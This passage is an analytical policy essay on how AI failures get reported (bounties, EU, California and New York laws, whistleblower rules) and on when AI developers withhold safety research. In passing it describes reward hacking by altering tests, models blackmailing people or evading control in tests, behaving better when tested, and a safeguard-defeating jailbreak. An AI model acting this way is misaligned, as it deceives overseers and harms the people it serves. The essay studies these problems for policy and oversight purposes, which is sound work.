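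Bounties pay for each failure that someone finds. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to defeat a new safeguard, and 339 people took part over about a week. Four passed all eight levels of the challenge, and the company paid $55,000. In an earlier trial, none of the 183 participants had found a method that worked on every question. Without the public challenge, the safeguard might have looked stronger than it was.

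Most bounties pay outsiders who find failures, not companies that disclose their own, so they raise p rather than r. An outsider may also have to keep her discovery secret to collect the money, in which case the company learns about the failure but other developers do not. To get companies to disclose, a funder would have to offer something they value, such as an advantage in bidding for government contracts.

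Paying for reports also attracts poor ones. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ran a bounty for security flaws from 2019 until January 2026, paying over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. By 2025, fewer than one report in 20 was genuine, and many appeared to be AI-generated. The maintainers ended the payments because volunteers were spending too much time on false reports. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that attackers could flood a reporting system to distract regulators from real incidents.

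A bounty can discourage trivial reports by requiring reproducible evidence and paying more for serious failures. Such evidence is easier to provide for a flaw that anyone can test than for a harmful conversation that happened once.

Payment may also weaken other reasons for reporting. Deci, Koestner and Ryan reviewed 128 experiments in 1999 and found that people who expected a tangible reward for an interesting task were less likely to continue it voluntarily afterwards. Most of these experiments used puzzles or games, so they are only indirect evidence about professionals reporting danger. Still, NASA receives thousands of reports a month without paying for them. A modest payment for the time spent writing a report may be safer than a large prize, because people are less likely to feel that they report only for the money.

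### Laws that require companies to report

In a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They argue that better methods are not enough unless developers also have stronger incentives and can be held to account. A legal duty to report is one such incentive.

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that requires some AI companies to report serious incidents:

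| Law | Who reports | Deadline and recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; national authorities | No general duty to publish reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; the EU's AI Office | No general duty to publish reports |
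| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; the state's emergency office, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours; the state | Annual reports from a new oversight office |

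California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow in January 2027. The EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so Article 73 will have little practical effect before then.

These laws cover only a small part of the kinds of events reported to ASRS. Under the AI Act, a serious incident must have caused harm, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. California's definition covers death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, but not if the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. Most near misses fall outside both definitions. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face may fall outside California's definition, because nobody was hurt and it happened during a test.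 The false refund message would not qualify under either law.

Reporting deadlines generally start when the company becomes aware of an incident or decides that one has occurred. A company that reads its logs carefully therefore takes on more legal duties than one that doesn't. A regulator could reduce this problem by also requiring companies to search for incidents, and by being more lenient about failures that they find and report themselves.

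The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the hypothetical case, these fines would change the company's decision only if the regulator was very likely to detect concealment, or if being caught would also seriously damage the company's reputation.

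### Employees who speak out

Laws that protect employees who report their company's failures make concealment riskier. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

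SB 53's whistleblower protection does not cover everyone who might discover a failure. It excludes contractors who test models, because they do not count as employees under the act, and engineers whose jobs are unrelated to safety. California's general whistleblower law may still help those engineers, mainly if they report a violation of the law.

European Union rules are broader. They protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and since August 2026 they have expressly covered breaches of the AI Act. They also protect a person who goes to the press if the authorities fail to act or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. But many dangerous failures do not break any law, and the rules may not protect someone who reports such a failure.

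New York and Illinois each have a general whistleblower law that protects employees who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. An AI researcher could rely on one of these laws even if her employer had complied with every AI regulation. She would probably have to show that the danger was specific, which is difficult if her only evidence is a worrying test result.

None of these laws gives the public access to the underlying records. An employee may be able to tell a regulator about a transcript, but other developers will learn from it only if the regulator or the company publishes it.

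### What happened when clinical trials had to report

American medicine shows what a reporting duty achieves when regulators rarely enforce it. To stop drug companies and universities from hiding disappointing results, a 2007 law requires the organisations responsible for many clinical trials to post their results on a public website, usually within a year of completing the trial. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day.

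Anderson and colleagues reported in 2015 that only 13.4 per cent of 13,327 trials completed between 2008 and 2012 had posted results within a year. The government then issued more detailed rules, which took effect in 2017. In a 2020 paper in *The Lancet*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found that 40.9 per cent of 4,209 trials covered by these rules had reported on time and 63.8 per cent had reported at all. By then, the government had not fined anyone.

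The two samples are not directly comparable, so the clearer rules may not explain the whole improvement. Compliance also stopped improving after mid-2018. The duty seems to have made many results public, but without enforcement, more than a third of trials that should have reported results had not.

Some organisations may fail to report results because they lack staff to handle the reporting, rather than because they want to hide something. Goldacre and colleagues found in 2018 that companies had reported results for 68.1 per cent of the trials whose results were due under European rules, compared with 11 per cent for universities and other non-commercial organisations. Companies usually have more to gain from hiding a bad result, but they also have staff whose job is to deal with regulators. A small AI developer might likewise miss a deadline because nobody was responsible for the report,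 and a simple form would then help it more than a larger fine.

Researchers could calculate these rates because organisations have to register most trials before the results are known. Anyone can compare the register with the published results and name the organisations that are late. AI incident laws do not create such a list, so outsiders cannot see from the record that a company has concealed an incident. If developers had to register their major safety tests in advance, regulators could at least see which test results were missing. Learning about failures in ordinary use would still depend on victims, employees and investigators with access to the logs.

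## Safety hoarding and justified withholding

Incident-reporting laws do not require AI developers to publish their safety research. A company can withhold a training method that makes models more honest, or an internal study showing that a popular safeguard fails. It may do so because the work would help someone cause harm, because nobody had time to write it up, or because publishing would help a competitor. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay by a participant in a research training programme, uses the term "safety hoarding" for keeping research private for commercial or reputational gain. The writer is confident that leading developers keep some safety research internal, but is much less sure why.

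### The hoarding argument

The essay's central idea amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. Publishing a safety result helps a company's rivals.
2. The people who decide what to publish count that help as a loss.
3. The loss is greater than the credit the company would gain.

If all three hold for a result, a self-interested company will keep it private. The people deciding are mostly managers, lawyers and communications staff, but the researchers would usually like the credit.

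Everyday safety clearly has commercial value, so sharing it can help a rival. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models businesses that build products on a language model and pay for its accidents. Tsoy studies how much they invest in safety rather than what they publish, but the same formulas show what a business loses when its rival becomes safer. With two businesses, and ignoring any fixed fee for the model, each one's profit is proportional to the square of

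(2 − γ − 2c + γc′) / (4 − γ²)

Here c is the business's own cost per sale, including accidents, and c′ is its rival's, both as fractions of the most that any customer would pay. γ is the similarity of the two products, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose a business finds a safety method that cuts its cost from 0.4 to 0.3, while its rival's cost stays at 0.4. Giving the rival the method would reduce the business's profit by about 17 per cent if the products are close substitutes (γ = 0.8), but by only about 3 per cent if they are quite different (γ = 0.2).

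Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where the premise is weaker. One reader of the essay commented that a customer has little reason to care whether its supplier slightly raises the chance of a global disaster, since the harm would fall on everyone. Research that only reduced that chance would give rivals little to sell. The essay's writer replied that the two kinds of risk are hard to separate. For example, a model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks costs the customer money and is also a warning sign of something worse.

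### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Google DeepMind provides the best evidence that decision-makers count help to rivals as a loss. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) summarises the main changes as a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The company wanted to stop competitors from benefiting. Researchers also found it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in its products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute.

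Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, later confirmed the general point, saying that commercial pressure meant companies could not share some things as openly, and that this was a shame but understandable (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). Nolan's August 2026 article does not mention any relaxation of the rules. Hassabis announced that month that he would hand over day-to-day control, so his successor may change the rules.

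These reports concern AI research in general and do not show that DeepMind withheld any particular safety result. An embargo also delays a paper without suppressing it. But a paper that exposes a weakness in a product may well be a safety paper, and DeepMind would then have two reasons to hold it back.

It is harder to tell whether the loss from publishing outweighs the credit. For a company, much of that credit is the ability to attract researchers who want to publish. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks hiring, on research and advanced-engineering jobs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Among the companies Zeki tracks, DeepMind's share of hires fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Zeki suggests that the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. However, the fall is weak evidence that secrecy hurts recruitment, because rivals were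 also offering large salaries and valuable shares, and staff complained about low morale and the focus on commercial products.

Secrecy may also achieve less than managers hope. People at leading AI companies told Albergotti that researchers change employers so quickly that their work might as well be public. If so, a company that hoards a result gives up the credit for only a short head start. But informal talk mainly helps companies in the same city and is less likely to reach developers in China.

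A company may hoard safety research even when publishing it would not help rivals. It may have found a safety technique that it considers too expensive to use, and publishing the technique would invite criticism for not using it. It may worry that describing an unsolved problem will make it look bad. It may also save a result until new laws or public concern make safety more valuable, although someone else could publish the same result first.

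### What staff at OpenAI and Anthropic say

Accounts from OpenAI seem to conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there were developing safety systems but "Most of the work which is done isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that it published most of its research relevant to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled pushback on a few projects that drew attention to such risks.

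French-Owen and Gao could both be right, because they were describing different work. French-Owen had mostly seen practical projects on problems such as hate speech, self-harm and political bias. Gao also said he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure, so his experience does not contradict Adler's. *On closed-door AI safety research*, which collects these accounts, adds two from unnamed former employees. One, a policy researcher, said getting approval had become harder over the years, especially for a paper that described a problem without a solution. The other said the Superalignment team, which OpenAI has since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish.

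A prominent Anthropic employee told the essay's writer in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. A lead researcher there later said that colleagues were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Both sources were anonymous, and employees have reasons to speak well of their company.

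These accounts show that OpenAI and Anthropic leave some safety work unpublished and that some OpenAI staff met resistance, but not how much work was affected or whether managers feared competitors, bad headlines or something more defensible.

### Innocent explanations and costly publication

Much unpublished work probably has an innocent explanation. Writing a paper takes time, and a company under pressure to release a model will want its researchers to fix that model first. Many improvements are also small. An engineer who adjusts a published method to catch a few more harmful requests may not think the change worth a paper, although a hundred such adjustments could make a model much safer.

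Companies also publish safety research that hurts them. Anthropic reported that in some tests its model Claude would blackmail people or report a user's wrongdoing to the authorities. One reader of the essay complained that the press had vilified Claude because Anthropic was the only company publishing such research. Another thought Anthropic had presented the reporting of wrongdoers as a desirable feature, but a third pointed out that the company's system card listed it among "concerning extremes". Google DeepMind published its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders in the same year that the Financial Times described its new restrictions. These cases count against the idea that companies suppress whatever might embarrass them, though they don't prove that the companies acted against their interests overall, because publishing bad news can earn a company a reputation for honesty.

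Publication counts are also evidence against wholesale hoarding. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability accounted for 383 of the 2,157 papers from five leading companies (18 per cent), compared with 795 of 6,104 from six American universities (13 per cent).

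The companies wrote much less about problems that arise once people are using their products. Only 4 per cent of corporate papers and 6 per cent of university papers dealt with high-risk areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medical use and invented facts. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have commercial reasons to neglect these subjects, but universities wrote about them almost as rarely and have no such products to protect. Universities may have lacked the data, since companies control the records of how people use their models. The counts also don't show whether companies never did this research or did it and kept it private.

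### Good reasons to withhold

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. A working jailbreak for a capable model is an example, because anyone who reads it can use it. Computer security researchers handle such discoveries through coordinated disclosure, in which the discoverer tells the software's maker before telling the public. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has studied how AI researchers should publish risky work, notes that AI often lacks an obvious person to tell. If a new technique produces convincing fake videos, nobody can fix people's inability to recognize them. A jailbreak can be reported to the model's developer, who can at least try to fix it.

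Other safety results could make AI systems more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as an alignment technique. It then helped turn language models into profitable chatbots, and the profits paid for more capabilities research. A company might reasonably withhold a similar method to avoid speeding up the whole field. This explanation is less convincing if the company uses the method in its own products, because withholding it then slows only the company's rivals.

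A third concern is that papers about dangerous AI could end up in training data. A model trained on many claims that AI systems behave badly may become more likely to behave that way, which the researcher Alex Turner calls self-fulfilling misalignment. Turner suggests that developers filter such text out of the training data. He does not think pessimists should stop sharing their views, partly because their silence would make little difference among trillions of other pieces of text. Labeling a paper so that developers can exclude it is therefore a better response to this concern than withholding it.

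A company may also delay publishing a preliminary finding because a false alarm could make people take the next warning less seriously. This risk can justify a few weeks of checking, but not further delay once the checks are finished.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a company discovers a cheap way to reduce reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. For example, a model asked to repair a program might alter the tests so that the broken program passes. Customers would pay for a model that did this less, so the company has a strong commercial reason to keep the method secret. The company should still publish the method, which has no obvious criminal use. It could object that the method advances capabilities, but not very convincingly if it has already added the method to its own product.

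In a second case, the company discovers that its model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, and nobody knows how to prevent this. Competitors would gain little they could sell, so the company is more likely to stay silent out of embarrassment than rivalry. Publishing would warn everyone who relies on similar tests and let other researchers look for a solution. The company could take a few weeks to rule out a mistake. The lack of a solution justifies a longer delay only if an attacker could exploit the problem in the meantime.

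A third company finds a short piece of text that makes most models ignore their safeguards against helping with biological weapons. It should give the text to the other developers immediately and not publish it. Once they have had time to respond, it can report that the weakness existed and how well the repairs work. Deciding which details are safe to release is difficult. Partnership on AI imagines a student who reconstructs a dangerous system from parts its creators thought were harmless. Someone other than the discoverers should therefore check what they plan to publish.

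### How an outsider could identify the motive

Outsiders can tell very little from a company's silence alone, because the company could be busy, cautious or hoarding. Knowing whom it told privately would be more informative. A company that fears misuse of a jailbreak has a strong reason to warn the other developers whose models are affected, but a company protecting an advantage does not.

For example, suppose an investigator initially thinks caution and hoarding are equally likely. She expects a cautious company to warn its rivals 90 per cent of the time and a hoarding company to do so 20 per cent of the time. She should raise the probability of caution to about 82 per cent if the company warned its rivals, and lower it to about 11 per cent if it did not. This test works less well for results that advance capabilities, because a company could sincerely want to keep those from its rivals.

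To judge whether a company was justified in withholding safety research, an outsider could check whether it released the details after the danger had passed, and whether it treated flattering and unflattering results alike when they carried the same risk. If staff blamed a lack of time, a funder could offer to pay for a short write-up. If the company refused, lack of time would no longer be a good excuse.

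Most of this evidence is inside the company. The essay suggests that outside auditors could examine all of a developer's safety research under a confidentiality agreement and certify whether it shares enough. It also proposes comparing how many safety papers and other papers each company publishes over time. If only the safety papers declined, that would be suspicious, but the company might also have moved its researchers to other work.

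### A ladder between publication and secrecy

Navaie proposes a set of standards for alignment research that includes four levels of disclosure. The jailbreak for biological weapons shows how they differ:

| Level | What researchers release | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, the evaluation procedure and overall results | The testing procedure, with harmless examples, and how often each model failed |
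| L1, public with redactions | The same material without dangerous details, and the reason for removing them | A paper that omits the jailbreak |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who agree to conditions | The jailbreak itself, for outside testers |
| L3, delayed release | A notice and explanation now, and the material once the risk has fallen | The jailbreak, after developers have fixed their models |

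The idea is to separate the evidence for a safety claim from the details that would let someone copy a capability. Navaie compares this to the drug industry, where companies publish their trial plans and data on side effects but not how they manufacture the drug. L2 limits who sees the material and L3 limits when they see it, so the levels are not strictly in order of secrecy. A company could apply both to the same jailbreak.

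A committee would decide on each restriction. It would include the study's lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert. To approve a restriction, the committee would have to record five things:

- Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
- How plausible the misuse is and how much harm it could do.
- Whether redaction, controlled access or another measure would reduce the risk.
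- Which level of disclosure applies.
- A date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

The committee's members would sign a public log entry giving the level, the review date and the kinds of material withheld. Anyone could challenge the restriction or the committee's independence. A new committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would then review it.

The log could also protect researchers' credit. Partnership on AI gives the example of a researcher who loses credit for a discovery because she fears its misuse and cannot register it without publishing it in full. A dated entry with a hash of the withheld paper would let her prove later that she made the discovery first, much as Galileo did with his anagram.

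The procedure has some gaps. Navaie intends the ladder to cover legitimate commercial secrets as well as information hazards, but the committee's form covers only misuse. A company with an honest commercial reason would have nowhere to state it and might be tempted to invent a threat. A company may also replace the outside expert with its own safety team when the relevant knowledge is proprietary. Navaie still requires a named outside reviewer for claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures, and a formal board for claims that support releasing a model. But the company could classify its reward-hacking method as ordinary research and have only its own staff review it.

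Even disclosing that a restriction exists may sometimes be harmful. If nobody had realised that an attack was possible, a log entry could prompt people to look for it. Very vague entries would reduce this danger but also make the decision to restrict harder to challenge.

### Why no company wants to go first

A company that adopted these standards alone would have to document its work, wait for reviewers and pay for outsiders to attack its results. Its competitors could use what it published and spend that time improving their own models. Navaie calls this a first-mover disadvantage, and argues that companies won't accept it voluntarily because speed matters so much for funding, hiring and sales.

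In an invented example with two developers, adopting the standards costs a developer 3 units and produces safety benefits worth 2 units to each of them. A developer that adopts alone loses 1 unit, while its rival gains 2. If both adopt, each gains 1, but either could gain 2 instead by dropping out. Any reward of more than 1 unit for adopting would make it the better choice for both.

Navaie suggests three sources for that reward. Conferences and journals could accept major safety claims only from authors who meet the standards. Funders could set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. Regulators and government buyers could favour companies that comply.

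Conference rules would probably affect universities more than AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of their research on their own websites, and Strauss and colleagues had to collect it from there because the database they used contained no papers from Anthropic. Grants would pay for checks on published claims but would not make a company publish its own research. Government contracts seem more promising, because companies want them. Navaie describes the whole scheme as an untested proposal and warns that the extra work could shut out poorer research groups unless they get help paying for it.

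### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Companies may be willing to tell their rivals things they would not tell the public. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, tries to arrange such exchanges. In June 2026, its executive director listed its members as the four founders, Amazon and Meta (Meserole, 2026). The list does not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

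In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of advanced AI, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are flaws such as jailbreaks or weaknesses that let someone plant harmful examples in training data, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and the Forum gives signs of a cyberattack as an example. Capabilities of concern include a model's ability to help with biological weapons or to act autonomously.

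The agreement covers the jailbreak case well. It might also cover the model that behaves differently when tested, if the members regard that as a dangerous capability. It seems not to cover the method for reducing reward hacking, where the commercial motive for hoarding is strongest, because public descriptions of the agreement mention hazards but not remedies.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the agreement works, because the companies exchange information privately and have not published the full text. It is unclear how binding the commitments are or how much each member contributes. A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that the sharing system was in place and covered biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats.

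One sign of the agreement's limits is that Anthropic began checking its own tests only after OpenAI's public disclosure in July 2026, although OpenAI's near miss had happened in May. The warning either did not reach Anthropic through the Forum or did not seem urgent enough to act on. The failure may also have begun inside OpenAI, before the agreement could help.

The members have also used the Forum to counter commercial imitation. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about Chinese companies that train models on the outputs of American ones, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment. This work has a safety reason, because copied models may lack the original safeguards, but American officials also estimated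 that the copying cost the companies billions of dollars a year in profit. The companies had little to lose by cooperating, because the information helped all of them against outsiders.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a three-tier scheme for deciding what to share from biological safety tests. The scheme balances openness against the risk of spreading dangerous information or drawing attention to it. In a May 2026 paper, the Forum said that companies needed clearer frameworks and protections before they would share more.

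Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate standards body without government oversight. They hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Hassabis proposed the idea and modelled it on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. If the new body adopted common rules on withholding, they would reduce the disadvantage of sharing first, but the companies with the most to gain from secrecy would help write them.

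### Can the exceptions swallow the norm?

A critic could object that requiring companies to publish safety research unless they have a good reason not to will achieve nothing, because a company can always find one. Almost any useful safety method makes a model more capable in some way, and almost any description of a weakness could help an attacker. Partnership on AI warns that a company could protect its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility".

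Navaie's public log makes this harder by requiring named people to defend each restriction. It would also show how often a company restricts its work. A company that withheld parts of 40 studies out of 50, while similar companies withheld parts of five, would need to explain why. But as with incident counts, the comparison would penalise companies that kept honest records.

Navaie also proposes random checks on published claims and materials, and funders or regulators could extend these to restrictions on sharing. If outsiders reviewed one restriction in ten, a company with 20 unjustified restrictions would have about an 88 per cent chance of facing at least one review, compared with 10 per cent for a company with a single valuable secret. Random checks would therefore discourage routine abuse more than the hoarding of an occasional breakthrough.

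The larger problem is research that companies never log. Navaie's committee reviews restrictions on studies that researchers intend to report, so a company can avoid review by not mentioning a study. A law could require companies to publish their safety research, but the essay raises the concern that they would relabel it as capability research or do less of it. Auditors could find some of the omitted or relabeled research by comparing the log with a company's internal list of projects, including those it does not call safety work.

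Time limits would help with the restrictions that do get logged. Under Navaie's procedure, the committee sets a date to reconsider each restriction but does not have to release anything then. If the material became public on that date unless a new committee renewed the restriction, the company would have to keep justifying its secrecy. It could probably justify withholding a jailbreak that still worked, but it would struggle to justify withholding a method that made its own product more reliable.
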